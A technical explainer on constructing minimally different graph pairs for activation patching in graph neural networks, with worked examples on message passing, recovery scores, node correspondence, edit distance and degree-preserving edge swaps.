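# Constructing minimally different graph pairs for activation patching in graph neural networks

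## How graph neural networks compute and what activation patching compares

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so can a road map or a friendship network. A graph neural network takes a graph as input and predicts something about one node, one edge or the whole graph.

Activation patching tests which internal values of a trained network determine its output. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some values from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers developed the method mainly on language models, where the two inputs are sentences that differ in a word or two. Work on graph networks is much newer. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first automated search for circuits (small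 sets of components that carry out a task) in a graph network. They score components with attribution patching, a faster, gradient-based approximation of activation patching. Patching a graph network requires two graphs that differ in one property and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Constructing such a pair takes more care than swapping a word because of how these networks compute.

### Message passing

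A graph has a set of nodes V and a set of edges E. Every node v has a feature vector x_v, a list of numbers that might encode an atom's element and charge. An edge between v and w may also have a feature vector, e_vw, which might encode the type of a bond or the length of a road. N(v) is the set of v's neighbours, the nodes that share an edge with it.

Most graph networks stack several layers that all follow one rule. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, wrote it as two equations:

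m_v(t+1) = Σ over w in N(v) of M_t( h_v(t), h_w(t), e_vw )

h_v(t+1) = U_t( h_v(t), m_v(t+1) )

In this rule, called message passing, h_v(t) is node v's vector after t layers, and h_v(0) = x_v, the node's features. The message function M_t computes a message from the vectors of two neighbouring nodes and the features of the edge between them. m_v(t+1) is the sum of the messages from all of v's neighbours, and the update function U_t combines it with h_v(t) to give h_v(t+1). M_t and U_t are usually small neural networks with the same weights for every node. A mean, maximum or minimum can replace the sum.

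In an example small enough to work by hand, three nodes a, b and c form a row, with an edge a–b of weight 1 and an edge b–c of weight 3. Each node has a single number as its feature: 4 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. Each message is the neighbour's value times the edge weight. A node's new value is the sum of its incoming messages minus its old value, or zero if the result is negative.

| Node | Old value | Message total | Total minus old value | New value |
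|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1×1 = 1 | −3 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1×4 + 3×2 = 10 | 9 | 9 |
| c | 2 | 3×1 = 3 | 1 | 1 |

A second layer with the same functions gives 9 for a, 0 for b and 26 for c. Node a has no edge to c, but c's feature has now reached a through b, because 6 of the 10 units that b collected in the first layer came from c. Each further layer extends a node's receptive field, the part of the graph that can affect its output, by one step.

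*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 architectures, splits a graph neural network layer into a part that determines where information moves and a part that determines what moves. This split is useful for patching because a patch overwrites a node's vector, which changes what moves, while the edges of the graph used in the patched run still determine where it moves.

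### Renumbering the nodes

A computer has to store the nodes in some order, so the features become the rows of a matrix X and the edges become an adjacency matrix A, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. That order is arbitrary, as Veličković (2023), in *Everything is Connected*, points out, and a graph network should give the same answer whichever order the programmer picks. If P is a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros and ones that reorders rows, the requirement takes two forms:

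F(PX, PAPᵀ) = P F(X, A)  (equivariance)

f(PX, PAPᵀ) = f(X, A)  (invariance)

The first applies when the network returns one result per node, so that reordering the nodes reorders the results in the same way. The second applies when it returns one result for the whole graph, which must stay the same when the nodes are reordered.

Message passing meets the first requirement because M_t and U_t don't use a node's row number, and a sum is the same in any order. *Neural Priority Queues for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives a short formal proof. In the example, storing the nodes in the order c, a, b changes the first layer's output from (0, 9, 1) to (1, 0, 9), but node b still holds 9.

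For a node-level output, such as what each protein does in a network of interacting proteins (Veličković's example), a classifier reads each node's final vector separately. For a graph-level output, such as whether a molecule is toxic, the network has to pool all the final vectors into one. The pooling step must also ignore node order, which *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) gives as the reason plain sums, means and maxima are so hard to improve on. Sum pooling over the three nodes gives 9 + 0 + 26 = 35. A node-level output responds only to changes inside that node's receptive field, while a pooled sum can respond to a change anywhere in the graph.

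### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Call the original input graph the clean graph, and the edited copy, on which the property under study or the right answer differs, the corrupted graph. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs, which carry over to graphs as follows:

1. Clean run: run the network on the clean graph and save its internal values.
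2. Corrupted run: run it on the corrupted graph and record the output.
3. Patched run: run it on the corrupted graph again, but at one chosen place overwrite the value with the one saved from the clean run. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the output.

The experimenter then repeats the third run for every place of interest. Zhang and Nanda list causal tracing and interchange intervention among the other names for this procedure.

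In a language model, the patching site, where the value goes in, can be a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). He and colleagues observe that all nodes in a graph network share the same weights, so one neuron has a separate activation for every node of the input graph. A patching site in a graph network is therefore a node and a layer, and optionally a neuron.

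A simpler experiment would set the value to zero and check whether the output gets worse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching because zeroing removes all the information the value carried, whereas a patch changes only what differs between the two inputs. For the same reason, patching cannot detect components that respond identically to both inputs, however much the task depends on them.

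The corrupted input determines what an experiment can find. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts about facts in the language model GPT-2 XL either by adding random noise to the key words or by replacing them with similar words. The peak patching effect was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend replacement. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also warn that the choice of corruption can change which circuit a search recovers.

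### Denoising and noising

The three runs above copy clean values into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether the patched values are sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run and tests whether the original values were necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Denoising and noising can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that is active only if A and B both are (an AND gate). Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks it. If C needs only one of the two (an OR gate), denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising just one doesn't break it.

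The aggregation step in a graph network can act as one of these gates. Suppose a node has two neighbours that both send 5 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. With maximum aggregation, denoising one neighbour restores the result to 5, and noising one leaves it at 5, so the pair behaves like an OR gate. With minimum aggregation, it behaves like an AND gate. If the corrupted values are larger than the clean ones, the two gates swap. With sum aggregation, noising one neighbour lowers the total from 10 to 6, and denoising one raises it from 2 to 6, so either patch produces half the full change. An experimenter who only noised single neighbours in a network with maximum aggregation could conclude that neither neighbour matters. Chen and Yang (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, found that standard searches often detect only part of an OR gate, and they combine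 noising and denoising to find the whole gate.

Denoising can also mislead about where a computation happens. A value from a late layer already includes the results of all earlier layers, so restoring it can restore the output even though the computation of interest happened earlier. In the extreme case, patching every node after the last layer always reproduces the clean output, so the result gives no information about where the computation happened.

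### Measuring recovery

To compare sites, one needs a number. Let m be some measure of the output. For a classifier it is often the logit difference, the network's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda divide the change that a patch causes by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which gives the recovery:

R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

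Suppose m is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Then R = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so the patch closes three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A value of 1 means full restoration and 0 means no effect.

For example, in the three-node network, we can make a corrupted graph by exchanging the features of a and c, so that a has 2 and c has 4. The first layer now gives 0, 13 and 0, and the second gives 13, 0 and 39. We can then patch one node at a time after the first layer.

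| Run | Output at node a | R | Pooled sum | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | | 35 | |
| Corrupted | 13 | | 52 | |
| Patch b | 9 | 1 | 36 | 0.94 |
| Patch c | 13 | 0 | 51 | 0.06 |

Node c affects the output at a only through node b. The pooled sum also includes a small contribution from c's own value.

Both graphs in this pair have the same edges, so patching all three nodes after the first layer would bring R to exactly 1. This is no longer true when the edit changes an edge. If the corrupted graph keeps the original features but loses the edge b–c, its pooled sum is 3. Copying in the clean first-layer values of all three nodes raises the sum only to 9, a recovery of 6/32, or 0.19, because the second layer still has no edge along which b could send its value to c. This problem does not arise in a language model when the two prompts have equal length, because restoring a whole layer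 at every position restores the output.

R can fall outside the range 0 to 1. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score whole circuits with a ratio of the same form, and their results range from −0.47, which is worse than the corrupted baseline, to 1.25. R is also unreliable when the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is tiny, because the small denominator inflates any accidental change. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can give a false positive. The corrupted run tends to favour the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that only damages the network can lower that answer's score and look like recovery. They advise checking the scores of the right and wrong answers separately.

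### What lines the two runs up

To patch an activation, the experimenter must know which value in one run corresponds to which value in the other. In language models, word order usually determines this. Rai and colleagues use the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good model completes with "Mary". To corrupt it, they replace the second "John" with a random name. On the same task, Zhang and Nanda replace it with "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. If each name and the comma are single tokens (the units of text a model reads), the original and corrupted prompts have the same length and differ only at the tenth token. Each saved value then goes into the same position in the other run.

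This works more because of the shared template than because of the numbers themselves. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out that comparing scores position by position across a dataset requires every example to have the same number of tokens and every position to have the same meaning. Where that fails, they label stretches of text by role, so that "war" in one sentence lines up with "Black Plague" in another. They also found that ignoring position in GPT-2 small, which lets scores of opposite sign cancel across positions, changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% between different subsets of the data. Scores for a graph network can cancel across nodes in the same way, since each neuron has one value per node.

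A node's index is only the row in which the node happens to be stored, not a position in the graph. In the pair with exchanged features, suppose we copy row 2 of the clean run into row 2 of the corrupted run after the first layer. If both graphs are stored as a, b, c, row 2 is node b and the recovery at node a is 1. If the corrupted graph is instead stored as b, c, a, equivariance guarantees that the network's own output for each node is unchanged, but row 2 is now node c, and the same patch gives a recovery of 0. With this order, copying row 1 instead writes a's clean value over b's and gives a "recovery" of 3.25. A result that changes with the storage order is an artifact of how the graph was stored, and a graph of twenty nodes can be stored in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

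No choice of node order fixes this for two unrelated graphs. The tenth atoms of two molecules have no role in common, and one of the molecules may have fewer than ten atoms. Some datasets, such as the algorithm benchmark that He and colleagues use, give each node a number as an input feature. Like any other feature, that number stays with its node when the order changes, and it need not mean the same thing in another graph.

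When the corrupted graph is an edited copy of the clean one, each node can keep its identity through the edit. This makes it easier to establish the node correspondence, the map from each corrupted node to the clean node that provides its value. He and colleagues use this approach, keeping all nodes and edges and changing only the features, so the activations of the two runs match one-to-one. If the graphs have no common origin, matching their nodes requires evidence other than the node index.

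## What makes two graphs a minimal pair

Editing a copy of the clean graph makes the nodes easy to match, but it leaves open which edit to make. In language models the usual choice is a small change that flips the right answer. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of "The manager", which calls for "is", and "The managers", which calls for "are". For graphs, He and colleagues ask that the corrupted input line up with the clean one and that the corruption target the behaviour of interest. These requirements can be spelled out as four conditions. A clean graph G and a corrupted graph G′ are a minimal pair, for a given target property and a given network, if:

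1. the target property differs between G and G′;
2. the network's output differs between them;
3. every node that the experimenter wants to patch in G′ has a known counterpart in G;
4. any other quantity that the network could use to produce its output is, as far as possible, the same in both.

An edit can easily leave the target property unchanged. Suppose the property is whether the graph contains a triangle, and the clean graph has four nodes, all joined to each other. Each edge belongs to two of the four triangles, so deleting one edge leaves two triangles. A similar problem arises in one of the tasks that He and colleagues study, finding the nodes whose removal would disconnect the graph. The answer depends only on the edges, but their corrupted graphs keep all the edges and remove only a number that marks each node's position. The right answer is therefore the same in both graphs, and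 the resulting scores reflect how the network responds to position numbers. He and colleagues suggest changing the edges for tasks of this kind.

The target property can also change without affecting the output. Suppose a node has two neighbours, both holding the value 5, and the property is how many neighbours hold that value. Deleting one of the two edges lowers the number from 2 to 1, but a network that takes the maximum over neighbours still returns 5. This means the network doesn't compute the count, but recovery is undefined for the pair because it divides by the gap between the two runs' outputs, which is zero. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting in language models, kept only pairs whose clean score was positive and exceeded the corrupted score by more than 0.5. A filter like this limits the conclusions to inputs on which the network responds,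 so an experimenter should report how many pairs it removed.

Matching fails when an edit replaces a node b, which sits between a and c, with two nodes b1 and b2 that are each joined to a and c. If b held 9 in the clean run, it isn't clear where the 9 should go. Copying it into both new nodes makes a sum network deliver 18 to a, instead of the 9 delivered in the clean run. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes corruptions that change the number of tokens from its patching experiments, because the positions of the two prompts no longer line up. Deleting a node is less of a problem, because the remaining nodes keep their identity and the experimenter loses only the deleted node as a patching site.

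The last condition is the hardest to meet. In a graph made of a triangle a–b–c and a fourth node d attached to c, deleting the edge a–b removes the triangle but also reduces the edge count from 4 to 3. This affects even a network that only counts edges. In such a network, every node starts with the value 1, one layer sums the neighbours' values, and pooling adds up the results. Its output falls from 8 to 6, and patching either a or b after the layer gives a recovery of 0.5. An experimenter could easily mistake this for evidence that a and b carry information about the triangle. This graph is too small for a double edge swap, but in a larger graph such a swap can remove a triangle without changing the edge count or any node's degree.

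No edit changes exactly one quantity. Removing a triangle while keeping every node's degree fixed still changes how often a node's neighbours are joined to each other, and it often changes some distances between nodes. The experimenter has to decide which quantities matter, based on what the network can compute and what correlates with the label in the training data.

### What each kind of edit changes

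The choice of edit determines which property an experiment traces. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a sentence in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk. Replacing a name traces where the model represents the names. Making Mary the giver while keeping the opening words unchanged traces where the model represents which name receives the bottle and that name's position in the sentence. There are four main kinds of edit for graphs.

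| Edit | Stays the same | Changes besides the target |
|---|---|---|
| Edge flip | Nodes and their features | Edge count, two degrees, often distances and cycles |
| Edge-weight change | Edges and degrees | Total weight, sometimes the shortest paths to many nodes |
| Feature swap | All edges | Which features are next to each other, sometimes feature totals |
| Subgraph replacement | The rest of the graph | Usually several of the above at once |

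Adding or removing the edge a–b creates or destroys one triangle for every neighbour that a and b share. Its other effects depend on how the network aggregates messages. If a node's three neighbours hold the values 6, 3 and 0, deleting the edge to the neighbour with 0 leaves the sum at 9 but raises the mean from 3 to 4.5, because each remaining neighbour now counts for a half instead of a third. Graph convolutional networks, a common type, scale each message by the degrees of both endpoints, so changing one edge also rescales the messages along the other edges of a and b.

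A weight change is a smaller edit, but its effects can spread. Suppose the shortest route from s to t runs through a, with weights 1 and 1, and there is also a direct edge of weight 3. Raising the weight of a–t to 4 changes t's distance from 2 to 3 and adds 1 to the distance of every node that s can reach only through t. A weight of zero also isn't equivalent to a missing edge. It stops the edge from carrying messages in a network that multiplies messages by weights, but in a shortest-path problem it lets a path use the edge without adding any distance.

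Swapping the features of two nodes keeps the feature totals fixed, whereas overwriting one node's features doesn't. But a swap can still produce an implausible graph. For example, swapping the features of a carbon atom with four bonds and an oxygen atom with two gives an oxygen with four bonds, which real training molecules are very unlikely to contain. In language, Zhang and Nanda avoid this problem by choosing replacements that keep corrupted prompts in the same distribution as clean ones. A feature swap also can't change a purely structural property, such as whether the graph has a triangle.

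Replacing a subgraph is the least precise option. Turning a ring of six nodes into a star, with one centre joined to the other five, takes four edge deletions and three insertions. The degrees change from 2 everywhere to 5 at the centre and 1 elsewhere. If deleting one ring edge would already change the target property, the other six edits only add unnecessary differences between the two graphs.

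### Graph edit distance

Graph edit distance is the standard measure of how far apart two graphs are. *Function-Described Graphs for Structural Pattern Recognition* (2016) credits the framework to Sanfeliu and Fu, who in 1983 allowed six operations: inserting, deleting or substituting a node or an edge. Substituting means changing the features. Each operation o has a cost c(o), and the distance is the total cost of the cheapest edit path λ, a sequence of operations that turns one graph into the other:

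d(G, G′) = min over λ of Σ over o in λ of c(o)

*On the unification of the graph edit distance and graph matching problems* (2021) adds rules, such as that deleting a node also deletes its edges and that a new edge must connect two existing nodes. In the definition in *New Techniques for Graph Edit Distance Computation* (2019), the path may end at any graph that matches G′ up to renumbering of the nodes, so renumbering adds nothing to the edit distance.

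The distance depends heavily on the costs. The earlier three-node network has features 4, 1 and 2 on nodes a, b and c, and weights 1 and 3 on edges a–b and b–c. One of its two corrupted versions swaps the features of a and c, and the other deletes the edge b–c.

| Costs | Distance after exchanging features | Distance after deleting b–c |
|---|---|---|
| Every operation costs 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Node feature changes cost 0.25, the rest 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
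| Edge weight changes cost 0.25, the rest 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With equal costs, deleting the edge is the smaller change. Lowering the cost of feature changes reverses the order. In the last row, the lowest-cost path matches a in the clean graph with c in the corrupted one, since both hold 4, and changes the two edge weights instead of any features. So the costs can affect the node correspondence as well as the distance.

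*Graph Kernels* (2020) calls this freedom both an advantage and a disadvantage, because users can fit the costs to the application but must choose them carefully. *An Overview of Distance and Similarity Functions for Structured Data* (2020) adds that calculating the distance is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all graphs. This matters less when building pairs, because the edits that produced the corrupted graph form an edit path, and their total cost is an upper bound on the distance.

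A small edit can have a large effect. Deleting the middle edge of a ten-node path gives the same edit distance as deleting an edge from a complete ten-node graph. But the first deletion disconnects 25 pairs of nodes, while the second only lengthens the shortest path between one pair from 1 to 2. Edit distance is useful for comparing candidate pairs of the same type, but the fourth condition still needs a separate check.

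### Why extra differences blur the result

The argument for keeping the edit small has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Patching attributes shares of the output gap to patching sites.
2. Every difference between the two inputs can contribute to that gap.
3. Therefore, with extra differences, a site can score highly without carrying the target property.

The first premise needs care because the shares don't have to add up to 1, as with the AND and OR gates described earlier. The second premise includes the word "can" because a difference does no harm if the network ignores it. However, the experimenter rarely knows in advance what the network ignores.

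In the simplest case, the contributions add up. Suppose losing a triangle contributes 2 to the gap and losing an edge contributes 4. A site that carries only the triangle information then has a recovery of 2/6, or 0.33, and a site that carries only the edge count has a recovery of 0.67. If the contributions are 4 and −3, the gap is 1, and the two sites have recoveries of 4 and −3. When the contributions interact, there may be no unique way to divide the gap.

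Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". If random words replace both "Nobel" and "Peace", noising shows that several components are necessary but not which word each one depends on. Replacing one word at a time narrows this down. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that patching is most informative when the inputs differ in a controlled way. It also warns that a clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context. A smaller edit should make that less likely.

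The success of a broad corruption in one study provides little evidence against minimality, or about which corruptions work well. He and colleagues studied a network trained to compute shortest paths. They set every edge weight to zero and exchanged the starting values of the source and all other nodes, which is about as broad as a feature change can be. Their method still found the ten-connection circuit that theory predicts, out of 18,240 connections. But the network did only one task, and the aim was to find everything involved in it. Ranking connections by the size of their weights, which requires no corrupted graph, found the same circuit.

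### Two objections to minimality

Interchange interventions often use inputs that have almost nothing in common. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that adds three numbers x, y and z, and hypothesise that some location L stores x + y. To test this, they run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the value of L with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The test is precise even though all three numbers differ between the inputs, because a causal model (an explicit account of which quantity depends on which) predicts the exact output of every swap.

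A minimal pair would be a weaker test here. If the second input is (4, 2, 3), the patched output is 9 whether L stores x, x + y or the whole sum. With (4, 5, 6), the patched output would be 9, 12 or 15, respectively.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) measures how well a causal model fits by the proportion of swaps for which it predicts the right output. For a hand-built network that compares two pairs of shapes, the causal model was right for every swap among the 81 possible inputs. *LLM Enhancers for GNNs* (2025) applies the same idea to swaps between whole synthetic graphs.

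So an experimenter who already has a causal model doesn't need minimal pairs, and may do better without them. Someone still looking for a hypothesis has no predicted outputs to compare with, only the difference between the two runs. Arbitrary graph pairs also have the matching problem, because the nodes of two unrelated graphs don't have fixed slots the way x, y and z do in the adding network.

The other objection is that a small edit may reveal only one of several mechanisms, because patching misses components that respond identically to both inputs. Mueller also raises the problem of overdetermination, where removing one of two sufficient causes changes nothing, as in an OR gate. In graphs, this problem arises even before patching. If two separate routes of length 4 lead from s to t, lengthening one leaves the distance at 4, so the experimenter discards the pair. A collection of single-edit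 pairs will therefore contain too few graphs whose answer has more than one sufficient cause. Including such graphs requires a larger edit, which in this example would lengthen both routes.

Mueller also describes how the small language model Pythia 70M continues a numbered list with "4". Researchers found that this seemingly simple behaviour combined two mechanisms, one that promotes the next item in a sequence and one that copies earlier parts of a list. Mueller recommends more diverse datasets, plus held-out data that differ in controlled ways. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow variations to explore a circuit and wide ones to confirm it. For graphs, this means starting with one kind of small edit and then repeating the experiment with other kinds.

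### Averaging over many pairs

Averaging over pairs removes differences that vary independently of the target property. Suppose that breaking a triangle contributes 2 to the gap, while a change in edge count contributes +1 in half of the pairs and −1 in the other half. The mean gap is then 2, which is the effect of breaking the triangle alone. But if every pair breaks its triangle by deleting an edge, the change in edge count contributes +1 every time, and the mean gap is 3 no matter how many pairs are added.

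Averaging can also merge separate mechanisms into one circuit with a good average score. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of two language tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 means it fully reproduces the model's behaviour. But the two tasks used different mechanisms, since the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes and the one found on the boxes alone scored only 0.12 on addition.

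They then compared variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports little overlap between the circuits that GPT-2 small uses for different sentence templates in a single grammar task. The closest thing to a template in graph data is probably the graph's size or family.

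Still, circuits that look different may do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models, varying only how common the input tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but in all except the smallest model, a core that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of the performance. Both sets of results are reasons to group the pairs before averaging. Rai and colleagues group examples by their patterns of attribution scores. With graphs, one could also group by kind of edit and graph family, then test whether the sites found in one group matter in the others.

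### A contrast: patching between a grid and a ring

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) used graphs from two different families, a 4×4 grid with 24 edges and a ring with 16. They patched a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, rather than a graph network. Each prompt was a random walk on one of the graphs, whose 16 nodes were English nouns, and the model had to predict the next word, which should be a neighbour of the current one.

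The experiment used 200 pairs of prompts, each pair made up of one walk from the grid and one from the ring. Both walks were 1,400 tokens long and ended on the same word. The model's internal vector at that final word was patched one layer at a time. The score was the average logit of the word's neighbours in the clean graph minus the average logit of its neighbours in the corrupted graph.

They also computed a second contrast for neighbours in the clean graph whose edge to the final word never appeared in the corrupted prompt. They did this because, if the model only copies transitions from its prompt, a patch might merely strengthen neighbours whose edges had already appeared there. A positive value for this contrast means that the patched run favours the unseen neighbours.

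| Layer patched | Recovery | Contrast for unseen edges |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The near-complete recovery at layer 30 is unsurprising, since the model reads its prediction from this same vector soon after. The result for unseen edges is more interesting, because by layer 26 the patch makes the model favour neighbours that never appeared in the corrupted prompt, so it does more than amplify what was already there. But the patched vector came from the clean run, and a walk of that length over at most 24 edges very likely crossed them all, so the model could still have copied these transitions from the clean prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the overall graph probably operate together. Adding the average difference between grid and ring vectors to ring prompts recovered 0.449 of the gap,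 compared with 0.019 for a random vector of the same size, which supports the existence of such a representation.

The grid and the ring meet the first two conditions, and their shared final word provides a match at the one position that matters. They fail the fourth by a wide margin. The grid has 50% more edges, its degrees range from 2 to 4 while every ring node has degree 2, and it has many four-node cycles while the ring has none. The two most distant nodes are 6 steps apart in the grid and 8 in the ring. The experiment shows that the patched vector separates the two families, but any of these differences could be responsible. To find out which, one would have to start from the grid and change one thing at a time, for instance by removing a single edge and checking whether the patch restores the logit of the neighbour that edge led to.

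## Keeping node count, edge count and degrees fixed

Deleting one edge looks like the smallest possible edit to a graph, but it never changes the target property alone. A node's degree is the number of edges it has. If an edit flips the edge a–b, then

|E′| = |E| ± 1

deg′(a) = deg(a) ± 1 and deg′(b) = deg(b) ± 1

with a plus if the edit adds the edge and a minus if it deletes it. All other degrees stay the same.

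For many target properties, the sign of the difference in edge count is fixed too. Deleting an edge can destroy a triangle but never create one, so a corrupted graph that loses its only triangle through a single flip always has one edge fewer than the clean graph. The same holds for connectivity and for shortest-path distances, which a deletion can lengthen but not shorten. Averaging over such pairs therefore doesn't remove the effect of the edge count.

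### The double edge swap

A double edge swap replaces two edges a–b and c–d with a–d and b–c. Each of the four nodes loses one edge and gains one, so the edge count and every degree stay the same. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) traces the operation back to Petersen in 1891.

An edge edit that keeps every node's degree needs at least two deletions and two insertions. Each node must gain as many edges as it loses, so the edit must insert as many edges as it deletes. If it deletes only a–b, then a and b each lose one edge, and the only single insertion that restores both degrees is a–b itself.

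Every edit that deletes two edges, adds two and keeps all degrees fixed is a double edge swap. If the deleted edges shared a node x, as in u–x and x–v, then x would need two new edges and u and v one each, which would put the same two edges back. So the deleted edges have four different endpoints, and the new edges must join those endpoints in a different way. More generally, *On the swap-distances of different realizations of a graphical degree sequence* (2012) shows that the difference between any two graphs with the same degrees can be split into closed loops of alternately deleted and inserted edges. A double edge swap is the shortest such loop.

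The price is four edge changes instead of one.

### The house, the 5-cycle and K(2,3)

The "house" graph has a square c–a–b–d and a roof node r with edges to a and b. Its only triangle is a–b–r. Deleting a–b leaves a cycle through all five nodes. Replacing a–b and c–d with a–d and b–c instead gives the complete bipartite graph K(2,3), in which a and b each have an edge to all of c, d and r, and there are no other edges. (The synthetic dataset BA-2Motifs uses the house and the 5-cycle to mark its two classes.)

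| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Degrees of a, b, c, d, r | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 5 | 6 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 5-cycle | 5 | 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| K(2,3) | 5 | 6 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |

Both edits remove the triangle, but only the swap keeps the other columns fixed. We can see what this means for patching in a GNN where every node starts with the value 1 and each layer replaces a node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values.

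| Graph | Layer | a | b | c | d | r | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| K(2,3) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 5-cycle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| House | 2 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| K(2,3) | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 5-cycle | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

After one layer, each node holds its degree, so the house and K(2,3) agree at every node and first differ at layer 2. The house and the 5-cycle already differ at layer 1.

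If the network adds up the layer-2 values, its output is 30 for both the house and K(2,3). Each node passes its degree to each of its neighbours, so this sum equals the sum of the squared degrees, which a double edge swap can't change. The output gap is therefore zero, which makes the pair useless for patching this network but shows that the network isn't using the triangle.

The 5-cycle pair does not show this. The output is 30 on the house and 20 on the 5-cycle. Copying a's layer-1 value from the house into the run on the 5-cycle raises the output to 22, a recovery of 0.2. Copying b's value gives the same recovery, and copying the value of c, d or r gives a recovery of 0. As with the edge-counting network, these recoveries reflect degrees, not the triangle.

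Now suppose the network subtracts 6 from each layer-2 value, sets negative results to zero and then adds. The output is 2 for the house and 0 for K(2,3), so patching is possible. Patching layer-1 values has no effect, even if the experimenter patches all five at once, because each value replaces an identical one. This doesn't mean that layer 1 is irrelevant. Any nonzero recovery there points to a mistake in the code, such as a wrong node correspondence. After layer 2, a and b each give a recovery of 0.5 and the other nodes give 0.

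The agreement at layer 1 assumes that all nodes have the same features and that a message doesn't depend on the sender's degree. If node features differ, the swap changes which features a node receives, and the runs can differ from the first layer on. In a standard graph convolutional network, messages do depend on the sender's degree, so node a's layer-1 value, before any weights are applied, is 1.08 in the house and 1.12 in K(2,3).

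Even the second network responds to the edge between a and b, the two nodes of degree 3, and not to the triangle. The house has this edge but K(2,3) doesn't. Two squares that share one edge contain no triangle, yet the network also outputs 2 for them. The swap rules out edge count and degrees as explanations, but not every other difference between the graphs.

### Degree as a shortcut

These are hand calculations, but there is also evidence that trained networks rely on degrees. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, analyse a network with one linear layer followed by sum pooling. Its output is

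w₁ · Σ x_v + w₂ · Σ deg(v) x_v

where x_v is node v's feature vector, w₁ and w₂ are learned weights and both sums run over all nodes. The edges affect the output only through the degrees.

They also trained nonlinear networks on a task in which the label depended only on the node features and the edges were random. A network that received the edges reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 97.5% for the same network without them. In another test, they trained a network on graphs in which every node had degree 5. With the labelling rule unchanged, it scored 100% on graphs in which every node had degree 10 or 15, but 75.9% on star graphs, in which the only edges connect one node to all the others. These experiments show that networks use graph structure even when it is irrelevant to the label, but not that they use degree over a structural property that would help.

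*Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang et al., 2024) comes closer to that question. In link prediction, a model has to distinguish hidden edges from unconnected pairs of nodes. Benchmarks usually draw the unconnected pairs at random, but a node with many edges is more likely to appear in a randomly chosen edge. A score that only multiplies the two nodes' degrees therefore ranked a real edge above an unconnected pair 83% of the time, averaged over 90 graphs, and placed 13th among 26 methods, four of which were graph networks. When Aiyappa and colleagues drew the unconnected pairs with the same bias towards high degrees, the figure fell to 54%, close to chance, and the score came last. Graph networks trained on the degree-matched pairs were also better at finding communities, which suggests that the usual training data had led them to overfit to degree.

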